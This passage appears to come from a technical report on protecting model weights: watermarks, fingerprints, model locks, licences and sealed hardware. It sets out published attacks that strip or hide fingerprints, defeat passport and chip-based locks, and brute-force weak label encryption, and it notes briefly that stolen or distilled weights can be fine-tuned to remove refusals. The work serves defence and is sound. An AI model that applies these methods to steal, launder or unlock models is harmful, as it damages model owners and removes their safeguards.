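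For now, the slowness of encrypted inference is the strongest protection against extraction. *Cerium* takes 43 seconds per prompt to run Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, so sixteen million prompts would take about 22 years, and generating full answers would take longer. This protection will weaken as encrypted inference gets faster.

### What stays out of reach

These attacks cannot yet recover the exact weights of large models. Llama 3 8B has about 6,700 times as many weights as the CIFAR10 network, which has 1.2 million, and the attack on production models recovered only one layer, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. Encryption therefore still protects exact weights that a customer cannot work out from the model's answers.

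The weights are valuable partly because their holder can fine-tune them. A thief with the original weights could continue the training, keep abilities that rarely show up in answers, and train away the model's refusals. A distiller has to start from another model and can transfer only what the collected answers contain, but still ends up with weights to fine-tune at will. Anthropic warns that the original's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model. Hiding the weights therefore protects less against misuse than against competitors getting an exact copy.

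## Watermarks and fingerprints: proving a copy instead of preventing one

Watermarks and fingerprints may let a model's owner prove where a copy came from, even if the owner cannot prevent copying. They leave the model readable and fully usable. The evidence helps only if a court, a hosting site or a customer acts on it.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions two cases from 2024. In one, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It turned out to be a proprietary model that its owner had shared privately with early users. In the other, the developers of Llama3-V had built it from another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without giving credit. They withdrew it after outsiders questioned the model and noticed the resemblance. The owner of miqu-1-70b needed to know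 who had leaked it, while the MiniCPM team needed to show that Llama3-V came from its model.

### A message in the weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) hid a 256-bit message in one layer of an image classifier. The owner keeps a secret table of random numbers, with one row for each bit. To read a bit, the owner averages the layer's weights across its filters, multiplies each average by the matching number in that bit's row, and adds up the products. The bit is 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise.

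For example, the weights (0.4, −0.2, 0.3) and the row (1, 1, −1) give 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the bit is 0. Changing the weights to (0.5, −0.1, 0.3) gives 0.1 and makes the bit 1. Making such changes after training raised the classifier's error rate from 8.04% to 10.57%. Uchida and colleagues therefore included a penalty for wrong bits in the training objective, so that the network learned the message and its task together, and its error rate was 7.97%.

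Fine-tuning left all 256 bits intact. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, also left them intact until it had removed 65% of the layer. At 80%, two bits were wrong. Writing a second message over the first flipped 30.9% of the bits in one layer and 0.4% in another. About 177 bits were still correct in the worse case, while an unrelated network would match about 128. The chance of an unrelated network matching 177 or more is below one in a billion, provided the owner chose the table at random beforehand.

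The owner needs the suspect's weights to read the message, and a thief who only sells answers never shows them.

### Secret triggers

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, devised a watermark that the owner can check by querying the model. They took 100 abstract images, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and trained an image classifier on them along with its normal data. The marked classifier returned all 100 secret labels. An unmarked classifier returned 7 of them when there were ten possible labels, and 1 when there were a hundred. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Researchers use secret questions and answers in the same way to mark language models, and usually call them fingerprints.

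Such a mark has to change some of the model's answers. Any lasting mark may have to do this, since Barak and colleagues also found in their obfuscation paper that indistinguishability obfuscation would erase any watermark that leaves every answer unchanged.

### How often an innocent model matches

Suppose that the owner has n triggers and that an innocent model gives the secret answer to each with probability p. If the matches are independent, the chance of exactly k matches is

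C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k triggers out of n. With three triggers and p = 0.1, the chance of exactly two matches is 3 · 0.01 · 0.9 = 0.027. Adding the 0.001 chance of three matches gives 0.028 for at least two.

For 100 triggers and ten possible labels, as in one of Adi and colleagues' tests, the chances are:

| Matches out of 100 | Chance that an innocent model does at least this well |
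|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | 5.8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The evidence would therefore still be overwhelming even if a thief destroyed half of the triggers. The right threshold depends on how many models the owner tests. An owner who checked 200,000 innocent models and accused every one with at least 20 matches would make about 400 false accusations. With a threshold of 30, there would almost certainly be none.

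### A statistical mark in generated text

Owners can also mark everything a language model writes. In a widely used scheme that Kirchenbauer and others published in 2023, the owner secretly assigns each token a random part of the vocabulary, called its green list. When the model chooses the next token, the software adds a small bonus to the scores of tokens on the previous token's green list. Anyone who knows the lists can check a text for the mark by counting its green tokens.

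If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text from another source should contain about 50 green tokens. The chance of it containing 80 or more is about one in 400,000. Short texts give weaker evidence, and an answer with only one correct wording can't be watermarked.

A text mark may also help detect distillation. A distiller will probably never ask the trigger questions, but every answer they collect carries the text mark. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which models trained on marked text began to produce the mark. The mark was much harder to detect than in the original model's text, and further fine-tuning destroyed it.

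### Marks for open weights

The software that favours green tokens is separate from the weights. Someone who has downloaded the model can delete that software, so a text watermark for an open model has to be built into the weights.

Christ and colleagues permanently add a small, secret random number to the model's score for each token in the vocabulary. To test a text, the owner adds up the numbers for all the different tokens in it. Text from the marked model tends to have a high total because the model uses tokens with positive numbers more often. In tests on OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights, responses of about 300 tokens were enough to detect the mark. The strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only when it had ruined the text, which scored 0 out of 100 for quality.

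The paper also proves that the mark is "unremovable" under certain assumptions. For a vocabulary of n tokens, an attacker must make a change nearly √n times as large as the one that added the mark, or roughly 50 times as large for 32,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that the attacker changes only these added numbers and that, as far as the attacker knows, the original could lie in any direction from the marked model. An attacker who has the original can use it instead of removing the mark.

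In practice, the user can remove the mark more easily by switching off the component for such per-token numbers, which the owner has to add. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that no prominent open model has one.

*GaussMark* (2025) avoids this by adding random noise ε to some of the model's existing weights. For any text, the owner can calculate a gradient g, which shows how a small increase in each of those weights would change the probability of the text. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the test value is

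Z = (ε · g) / (σ‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. Z tends to be high for text from the marked model, because the noise made that text more likely. For text written without any influence from ε, Z follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 4 about once in 30,000 texts. The mark doesn't slow the model down, but checking a text requires running the model and calculating the gradient.

Users of open models routinely change the weights for reasons unrelated to theft. They quantize them (store them with fewer bits), prune them, fine-tune them, or merge related models by averaging their weights. Averaging a GaussMark model equally with its unmarked original would halve the noise and roughly halve Z. A text that had scored 6 would drop to about 3 and still stand out, but one that had scored 3 would drop to about 1.5 and look ordinary. Gloaguen and colleagues tested existing marks against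 all four changes and found that most survived some, but none survived all.

Later designs address specific weaknesses of earlier watermarks. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed to survive merging, and tests it across several fine-tuned models, repeated merges and three merging methods. *OpenStamp* (2026) puts the watermark in the layer that turns the model's internal values into token scores. It withstands paraphrasing and fine-tuning better than earlier watermarks, but its detector does not yet have statistical guarantees, which a court would probably want.

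### A different fingerprint for each customer

To trace a leak, the owner can put different fingerprints in each customer's copy. This takes many fingerprints, but embedding them by training the model to give random answers to ordinary questions damages the model. Earlier schemes embedded at most about 100 fingerprints.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses answers that are sensible but uncommon as fingerprints. Suppose a model completes "The best season to visit Kyoto is" with "spring" 55% of the time, "autumn" 27%, "summer" 8%, "winter" 5% and "April" 2%. The method skips the most likely answers until their probabilities add up to at least 80%, here "spring" and "autumn", and picks one of the next three at random. If it picks "winter", fine-tuning then teaches the model to give that answer every time. The change is small, so the team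 could put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B without a significant loss of ability.

If every fingerprint is unique to one copy, two customers can evade detection by running both their copies on each question and refusing to answer whenever the outputs differ. Nasery and colleagues therefore put each fingerprint in a random subset of the copies. In their test with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving any given fingerprint. Out of 2,048 fingerprints, about 29 would be in all three colluders' copies, since 0.243³ is about 1.4%. The colluders cannot detect these, because their copies give the same response. An innocent customer's copy would contain only about 7 of the 29. With more than 2,048 fingerprints, the owner almost always identified at least one of the colluders.

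Larger groups of colluders are much harder to catch. The proven bound on the number of fingerprints needed grows with 2^K · K^(K+1) for K colluders, so going from three colluders to five raises the bound about 770-fold. Nasery and colleagues expect groups to stay small, because running five models for every question costs five times as much as running one.

That argument doesn't apply to colluders who average their weights into a single model. *BlackCATT* (2026) studies this attack in federated learning, where each participant receives a copy of the shared model. Ordinary individual marks identified a lone leaker about as well as the paper's scheme did, but failed when several participants combined their copies. The paper's scheme simulates such combinations during training and holds up better, although a participant could still leak an earlier, less protected version. *Efficient, Robust,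 and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead marks copies of an image generator so that any combination of them is unusable.

### Erasing a fingerprint or hiding it

Even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can erase fingerprints. *ImF* (2025) tested Chain & Hash, a scheme that pairs unusual questions with random words, on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. All the fingerprints worked at first, half worked after fine-tuning, and 20% after fine-tuning combined with a second attack. The effects of merging varied unpredictably from model to model. Nasery and colleagues' fingerprints, which use sensible but uncommon answers, lasted better, and over 60% of 8,192 survived fine-tuning.

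A thief who runs the model as a service does not need to erase anything. Nasery, Contente and colleagues assume that the thief knows how the fingerprinting scheme works but not the secret questions, and controls what users see. They attacked ten schemes on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models:

| Schemes | Share of fingerprint checks that failed |
|---|---|
| Eight schemes, including Chain & Hash and the sensible but uncommon answers | 100% |
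| EditMF, which edits stored facts | 94% |
| A text mark limited to certain topics | 65% |

The main attack exploits the model's overconfidence. A model that has memorised the answer "winter" gives it a far higher probability than an ordinary answer. The thief's software looks for such tokens at the start of a reply and blocks them, along with close variants. For several schemes, this blocking lowered the model's scores on standard tests by only about 5%. Other schemes use nonsense strings as secret questions. A small language model can recognise these as unnatural, so the thief can refuse to answer them.

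The lead author had also helped to design one of the defeated schemes, so unfamiliarity with how to use it does not explain its failure. The attacks stop the owner from seeing the fingerprints through the service but leave them in the weights. If a court ordered the thief to hand over the model, an expert could run it without the blocking software.

The topic-limited text mark did better because it does not depend on any single answer. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes one such fingerprint, which survived fine-tuning and paraphrasing on three models, while two older schemes often failed. However, the mark can spread beyond its topics. When Nasery and colleagues prompted their marked model with common English words, about 35% of the texts showed signs of the mark. They used such texts to learn which tokens were green after common words like "and",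 then made the model avoid those tokens.

### The impossibility theorem and its critics

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker can remove any text watermark if they can judge whether an answer is as good as the original (a quality oracle) and make small random changes that have some chance of preserving quality (a perturbation oracle). The proof also assumes that repeated changes can reach the whole range of good answers in a reasonable time.

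The attack is a random walk in which the attacker repeatedly changes a few words and keeps the new version if it is at least as good as the original. The meaning may drift, but that does not matter to someone who only needs an essay that would get the same grade. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on the starting text, and therefore not on the owner's secret key. A usable detector rarely flags text unrelated to its key, so it will almost certainly classify this text as unmarked.

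Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on three marking schemes for Llama 2 7B. The average detection scores, in standard deviations above chance, fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. All three ended below 1.645, a common threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones. The theorem covers marks in generated outputs such as text and images, but not a message that the owner reads from the weights.

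Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) dispute both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. In 4,555 tests, language models could always identify which of two starting texts an altered text came from, even after hundreds of changes, so the walks had not erased all trace of the original. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a measure of agreement with human judgements. They add that small steps may never lead from one good text to another. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time, for example, would produce muddled stories along the way.

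Their own attacks removed the mark in 26% of cases on average, or about 10% after excluding texts that people judged to be worse than the original. These averages overstate how safe the marks are, because an attacker can choose the best method. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed the mark of a scheme called SIR in 75% of cases, or 49% with quality preserved. The rewritten texts were still recognisable, so a walk can erase a mark long before the text stops resembling the original. Better judges than those available in early 2025 would also help the attacker.

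*Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects that a perfect quality oracle for computer code cannot exist, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does what the prompt asked. This limits the theorem but does little to protect owners. An attacker can run a few tests on the altered program instead of using a perfect oracle, and the paper's main result is that ordinary code obfuscation breaks a common type of code watermark.

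### False claims and disputes

A dishonest accuser can also claim a model that someone else trained independently. Liu and Zhang did this in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. Models trained for similar tasks often make the same mistakes, so examples made for the accuser's model can also work on someone else's. The false claims succeeded against every scheme that fitted the paper's general description of ownership schemes, including in a test on Amazon's image recognition service, Rekognition. *FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three newer methods and proposed a fingerprint designed to resist it.

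The usual defence is to register the evidence early. Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a time-stamped commitment to the triggers and their labels in a public record. The commitment can be a hash, which hides them and prevents later changes. This stops an accuser from choosing triggers to fit an existing model, but an accuser could still register adversarial examples and wait for a model that makes the same mistakes. In that case the p in the detection formula is far above one in ten, so the calculated odds are meaningless. A judge could check for this by trying the triggers on several unrelated models. Chain & Hash uses a cryptographic hash to choose the answers, so the accuser cannot pick convenient ones.

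Revealing a trigger to prove a claim can also make it useless in later disputes, because once it is public, other thieves can block it or train it away. An owner with 8,192 of Nasery and colleagues' fingerprints could reveal 100 at a time and have enough for 81 disputes. If 60 of the 100 still worked and an innocent model had at most a one-third chance of matching each, the chance of a false match would be below one in a million, by the bound in their paper. Adi and colleagues sketch a way to prove a match without revealing the triggers.

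A thief may add a second watermark and claim to be the owner. Time stamps and comparisons of earlier versions help settle the dispute. The true owner can produce a version without the thief's mark, but the thief started from the marked copy and may not be able to produce one without the owner's mark.

Even a genuine match shows only that the suspect's model came from a particular marked copy. The customer who received that copy may have leaked it, or an outsider may have stolen it from the customer's server. The owner has the same fingerprints and could leak a copy to frame the customer. A court would need other evidence, such as server logs, to establish who released the model.

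## Locked weights and licences: models that work only for authorized users

With a model lock, the owner hands over the weights, but the model gives good answers only to someone who also has a key. This is meant to make a stolen copy useless, whereas a watermark leaves it fully usable. The field is still small, and *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, a 2026 survey, finds locks much less developed than methods for proving ownership.

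### A disguised model is still a copy

The simplest way to disguise weights is to shuffle them. Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. Each row of the matrix W1 holds the weights into one hidden neuron, and W2 holds the weights out of all three, so the network computes

f(x) = W2 · ReLU(W1·x).

A permutation matrix P puts the neurons in a new order, and P⁻¹ restores the old one. The owner replaces W1 with P·W1 and W2 with W2·P⁻¹. For the input (2, 1):

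| | Rows of W1 | W2 | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (3, −1), (−2, 1) | 5, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 0 | 20 + 5 + 0 = 25 |
| Disguised | (−2, 1), (1, 2), (3, −1) | 2, 5, 1 | 0, 4, 5 | 0 + 20 + 5 = 25 |

The outputs agree for every input. ReLU treats each neuron separately, so it produces the same values in the new order, and P⁻¹ then cancels P:

W2·P⁻¹ · ReLU(P·W1·x) = W2 · ReLU(W1·x).

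A layer of 4,096 neurons has more than 10^13,000 possible orders, so nobody could guess P. But a thief does not need P, because the disguised file is a complete working copy that the thief can run, sell or fine-tune as it stands.

Any other disguise can likewise make a copied model harder to understand, but not harder to use. If a model runs unencrypted on the user's machine, the machine's memory holds all the numbers and instructions needed to produce the right answers, and anyone who copies them all has a working copy of the model.

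The model's owner could turn the shuffle into a lock by shuffling W1 and leaving W2 alone. The example then gives 5·0 + 1·4 + 2·5 = 14 instead of 25, and P becomes the key. A customer who can read P can apply it once, save the repaired weights and share them. The lock therefore works only if the customer's machine can use P but the customer cannot read it, for instance because P is stored in a sealed part of the chip.

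Even a hidden P gives little protection if the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. If a neuron in the public model has the weights (1.1, 1.9), an attacker can look for the shuffled row that points in nearly the same direction and find (1, 2). Multiplying each row by a secret number does not help, since the direction stays the same. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found this weakness in several published disguises that combine shuffling, scaling and added masks. Using the public model and typically less than 1% as much task data as the owner, they built copies that performed about as well as the original. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack on one such disguise, ArrowCloak. The attack needs the public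 model but no task data or queries.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes the weights of different neurons. Their attack on it worked only as well as one by an attacker who sees only the model's answers, but they did not test an attack adapted to the new disguise.

### Passport layers

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, built a lock into image classifiers. In such a network, each filter produces a grid of values, called a channel. A normalization layer then multiplies the channel by a scale factor γ and adds a shift β. An ordinary model file stores both numbers. Fan and colleagues leave them out and have the network calculate them from the filter's weights W and a secret set of numbers, the passport P:

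γ = Avg(W ∗ Pγ) and β = Avg(W ∗ Pβ),

where ∗ applies the filter to the passport as if it were an image. In a simplified case with the filter (2, −1), the passport (0.5, 0.4) gives γ = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The wrong passport (−0.3, 0.2) gives −0.8, which flips the sign of the whole channel.

With the right passport, a ResNet-18 network classified 94.62% of the CIFAR10 photographs correctly, compared with 94.85% for a network without passports. With a random passport, accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Fan and colleagues also simulated an attacker who has the weights and the original training data, keeps the weights fixed and retrains only γ and β. This attacker reached at most 70% accuracy on ResNet-18 and 84% on AlexNet, an older and simpler network.

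The signs of the scale factors explain much of this resistance. The owner chooses whether each sign is positive or negative and enforces that choice during training. Eight signs can encode a letter of the owner's name. When retraining pushes a factor towards zero, the channel fades out and the signal pushing the factor weakens too, so the sign rarely flips.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, found a way around this. They passed all of a layer's scale factors through a small added network and trained that network along with the factors. A small change in its weights can carry a factor across zero. These are the accuracies they recovered without the passport:

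| Network and images | With the passport | Retraining γ and β alone, 10% of the data | With the added network, 10% of the data | With the added network, 2% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 90.20% | 83.62% | 88.16% | 84.22% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR100 | 75.05% | 70.73% | 73.26% | 70.12% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 55.43% | 24.93% | 47.85% | – |

The attack also works with similar images that the owner never used. On a CIFAR10 network with an accuracy of 93.12%, 10,000 such images were enough to recover an accuracy of 92.17%, and 2,000 were enough for 85.67%. The attack is less effective on Caltech-256, which has more classes and fewer images of each. Still, a thief with a few thousand suitable images can get around a passport with some training and a loss of a few points of accuracy.

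A paying customer can remove the lock without any images. Since γ and β depend on the weights and the passport but not on the photograph, the customer can calculate them once, store them as ordinary numbers and share a model that no longer needs a passport. Fan and colleagues also describe two versions in which the customer never receives the passport. These models run without one, so they help to prove ownership but do not prevent unauthorized use.

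### A key inside the chip

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposes embedding a secret key in a chip, where the customer cannot read it. The owner publishes the weights on an ordinary model-sharing site, and customers buy the chip. Each key bit belongs to one neuron. If the bit is 1, the chip flips the sign of the neuron's weighted sum before applying ReLU. A sum of 3 becomes −3, so the neuron outputs 0 instead of 3. The owner trains the network with these flips in place, so the weights suit only that key. In tests on several networks and datasets, accuracy dropped by between 73.22% and 80.17% without the right chip.

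Breaking this lock by fine-tuning from a random key takes more computation than training a new model. But Li, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* that a customer can work out the key by querying their own chip.

The attack resembles the search for bends in the extraction experiments, but it is much easier because the weights are public and only the signs are secret. Suppose that a neuron's sum is 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 8. The customer enters (2, 1), where the sum is exactly 0, and then (2.1, 1), where it is 0.2:

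| Key bit | Value before ReLU | Neuron's output | Chip's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | changes |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0 | stays the same |

In a larger network, the customer has to move the input in a direction that leaves the other sums in the layer unchanged. After finding all the bits in one layer, the customer can calculate the inputs to the next layer and find its bits the same way. When no suitable direction exists, for example because a layer has more neurons than an earlier one, Li and colleagues replace the unknown signs with adjustable numbers between −1 and 1, train these to reproduce the chip's outputs for random inputs, and check the result.

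The attack needs a licensed chip but no training data, and with the correct key the customer can run the model at its full original accuracy on any hardware. Guessing a 100-bit key could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, but an attacker who can test the bits one at a time needs only about a hundred tests. Li and colleagues conclude that this lock and the variants they can foresee are insecure. The key must therefore be both unreadable and impossible to infer from the model's answers. In *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, Pasquini (2020) extracted secret key bits from the weights themselves of another keyed network with "relatively limited effort".

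*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) proposes softer locks for chips that have no protected key store. Some of these locks let the model run on the wrong hardware, but more slowly or less accurately, which may deter casual copying.

### Scrambled labels

*EncryIP* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) encrypts the labels a network learns and leaves the network's structure unchanged. Before training, the owner encrypts each label as three numbers. In the paper's example, label 7 becomes (4, 5, 8), and the network learns to output those three numbers for every image of that class. The software around the network then randomizes the numbers without changing the label they encrypt, and a customer decrypts them with a secret key.

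A ResNet-18 network protected this way classified 90.94% of CIFAR10 images correctly with the right key and 0.75% with a wrong one, which is worse than random guessing.

The scheme gives every customer a different key for the same model, so the owner trains only once. A key is a pair (a, b), and decrypting the ciphertext (u₁, u₂, u₃) means computing u₃/(u₁^a · u₂^b). In a toy version modulo 23, two customers hold the keys (4, 5) and (2, 2):

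| Ciphertext | Key (4, 5) gives | Key (2, 2) gives |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 18, 8), an encryption of 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (2, 18, 1), deliberately malformed | 12 | 3 |

Two customers' keys both decrypt ordinary labels correctly, but they decrypt a malformed ciphertext differently. The owner trains the network to return such a ciphertext for a secret test image. If only the second customer's key decrypts it to 3, a suspicious service that answers 3 for that image is using that key. In tests, this method identified the right customer nearly every time.

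The encryption is very weak. Its security proof relies on a mathematical problem that is hard only for large numbers, but Mu and colleagues set the size q to the smallest prime that is at least the number of classes. For ten classes, q is 11, so there are only 121 possible pairs (a, b), and a thief could try them all on a few labelled images. Even for 1,000 classes, there are only about a million pairs. The small q also limits the owner to 11 keys for a ten-class model.

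A thief who has the weights does not need to look for a key. Each label keeps the same three numbers throughout training, and the randomizing software is separate from the network. The thief can remove the software, run the network on one labelled image from each of the ten classes and record the three numbers it returns for each. If the network classifies these images correctly, the resulting table decodes every later answer and gives the thief the network's full accuracy of about 91%. *EncryIP* reports that five rounds of fine-tuning did not break the lock, but they used the encrypted labels, which an attacker would have no reason to use.

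Mu and colleagues also assume that customers do not collude. In the toy version, both keys satisfy a + 3b = 8 modulo 11. Two customers who compare keys can work out this rule, calculate everyone else's key, and frame another customer for a leak.

### Keys that customers can share

A newer lock uses some of the model's original weights as the key. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the owner finds a small set of weights that the model depends on heavily and changes them until the model is useless. The key lists their positions and original values. This may stop a thief who steals only the locked file, but a customer who applies the key has the complete original model.

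A key can also unlock only some of a model's abilities. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a language model that anyone can download and use for general purposes. The key is a secret permutation that rearranges a small part of the model's weights and unlocks restricted abilities. Unlike the shuffle with P and P⁻¹, this rearrangement changes what the model computes, because the owner fine-tunes the rearranged model for the restricted abilities. The key is far smaller than a separate set of weights, so it is also easy to pass on.

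*Locket* (2025) avoids secret keys for this reason. The provider checks what a customer has paid for and attaches small add-on networks called adapters that make the model refuse everything else. This works only while the provider runs the model, because a customer who had the weights could leave the adapters off.

### Open, Monetizable and Loyal

A company that wants to publish its weights and still charge for each use needs a model that requires new authorization for every answer. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) set this as a research goal in *OML*. The name stands for open-access (anyone can download the model and run it locally), monetizable (the owner can charge for every answer) and loyal (the model enforces the owner's rules before it answers).

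For each input x, the user sends the owner a short digest h(x), which need not reveal x. If the owner approves, they use a secret key to create a permission token for that digest. The model should answer normally when it receives x with the matching token, and badly otherwise. A user must not be able to forge a token or modify the model to work without one.

An ordinary digital signature check does not restrict a model to authorized users, because a user who controls the machine could delete the condition from an instruction such as "if the token is valid, run the model". Cheng and colleagues therefore want to entangle the check with the model so that removing it would destroy the model. They prove that indistinguishability obfuscation would make this possible, but nobody can yet obfuscate a useful network.

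They also prove that no design is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized answers. To prevent copying within an error ε, the owner must keep the number of answers N below a limit of the form

N < c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d measures the complexity of the model, δ is the attacker's chance of failure and c is an unknown constant. If the owner only needs to prevent copies that are twice as accurate, it can allow about four times as many answers. The formula assumes that the attacker's inputs are random, so an attacker who chooses them carefully may need fewer.

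Cheng and colleagues consider five ways to build OML:

| Option | What enforces the rules | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software disguise | Checks scattered through the network | No proof of security, and a determined attacker may remove them |
| Sealed hardware | A protected part of the chip, which decrypts the weights only for a valid token | Users and owners must trust the chip maker |
| Homomorphic encryption | The owner, who decrypts answers only for a valid token | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower |
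| Hybrid | Strong protection for a small core and disguise for the rest | Much of the model has only the weaker protection |
| OML 1.0 | Fingerprints and a cash deposit | Acts only after a violation |

The homomorphic version sends the user encrypted weights, as slytHErin's second arrangement does. It is vulnerable to the same Silver Platter attack unless the owner requires a proof of correct use, which Cheng and colleagues make optional.

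OML 1.0, the only version implemented, does not lock the model. Companies that want to host the model sign a licence, pay a deposit and promise to request permission for every answer. The weights contain fingerprints, which are secret questions with set answers, and inspectors posing as customers ask these questions. If a host gives the secret answer but has no matching permission on record, it loses its deposit.

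A host that skips permission for a share α of its queries escapes detection in n such checks with probability (1 − α)^n. If it skips permission for 10% of queries, it has about a 0.5% chance of escaping 50 checks. If it skips 1%, that chance is about 61%, and the inspectors would need about 500 checks to bring it below 1%. Cheng and colleagues fitted about 1,000 fingerprints into a model with 7 billion weights with little loss of accuracy, and roughly half or more of the fingerprints survived fine-tuning.

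The formula assumes that the host does not recognize the questions or hide the answers. Nasery and Contente, who worked on OML, later helped to show that hosts can do so under most fingerprinting schemes. OML 1.0 also cannot be enforced against someone who downloads the weights without signing or paying a deposit, or who uses them privately where no inspector can ask questions. It provides a way to charge honest hosts and catch careless ones, but the "loyal" part of the goal remains unsolved.

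### What open-weight licences forbid

Most publishers of open weights rely on a licence alone. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for its V3 model, allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as copies include the copyright notice and licence text. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 is more restrictive. It requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and it bans a list of harmful uses.

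The Chinese company Moonshot has tightened the licence terms for its models. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows such licences on his blog, reports that Moonshot added one condition to the MIT licence for its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in revenue must credit the model. The licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, restricts companies that sell access to models as a service. According to Willison, such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in 12 months. Seven providers were already offering K3 at the time, most of them at Moonshot's prices.

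These thresholds exempt small users and apply to companies that Moonshot could realistically notice and sue. A hosting company has to advertise the model to sell it, but someone who runs K3 privately could break the terms undetected.

Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, a legal guide, describes two cases from March 2026 as failures to give credit. In one, Cursor, a maker of coding tools, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. After this became public, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so the missing credit does not show that Cursor broke any rule.

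The other case looks more like a violation. According to Recording Law, the Japanese company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3 and deleted the original licence file. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping that text. In both cases, and in the earlier Llama3-V case, the first pressure came from outsiders who publicly identified the model, not from a court.

### What a licence adds to a lock

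A licence can forbid things that no lock can prevent once a customer has the key, such as sharing the key, saving an unlocked copy of the model or training a rival model on its answers. It can also forbid breaking the lock. These terms are useful because an authorized customer can open most of these locks, but can also be identified and usually has something to lose by breaching the licence.

The lock also helps the licence, because breaking even a weak lock can provide evidence of intent, as a fingerprint provides evidence of origin. A company that retrained passport factors or queried a chip bit by bit would find it harder to claim it did not know the terms than one that received an ordinary file.

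A licence has little effect on a thief who is anonymous or beyond the reach of the courts. It may also not bind someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to any terms. The owner would then have to rely on copyright or trade secret law, and a court might decide that copyright does not cover a file of learned numbers. Publishing the weights would probably rule out a trade secret claim. A court order cannot retrieve copies that have already spread, so an owner who needs the weights to stay secret has to keep them unreadable while the model runs.

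## Sealed hardware and encrypted models in deployed products

Companies that want to run a model on someone else's machine without exposing the weights mostly use sealed hardware, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The weights and the user's data stay encrypted until both are inside the TEE, where software decrypts them and computes on the plaintext at close to normal speed.

As with the XOR bundle, a machine has to unpack both files, but its operator is not supposed to be able to see inside the TEE.

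### From encrypted weights to an encrypted answer

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describe similar procedures:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights and puts the key on a key server, with a rule that says which hardware and software may receive it. The encrypted file can then sit on ordinary storage.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The chip computes a hash of the software as it loads. These hashes are called measurements, and any change to the software changes them.
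3. A verifier sends a random number that it never uses twice. The processor and the GPU answer with signed evidence that covers the measurements and this number, which is called attestation. The verifier compares the measurements with approved values and rejects outdated firmware. The fresh number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer.
4. The signed statement also contains a temporary public key made inside the TEE. The key server encrypts the model key under it, so only the TEE can recover the model key.
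5. The user's software checks a statement of the same kind and encrypts the prompt, or a key for it, so that only the TEE can read it.
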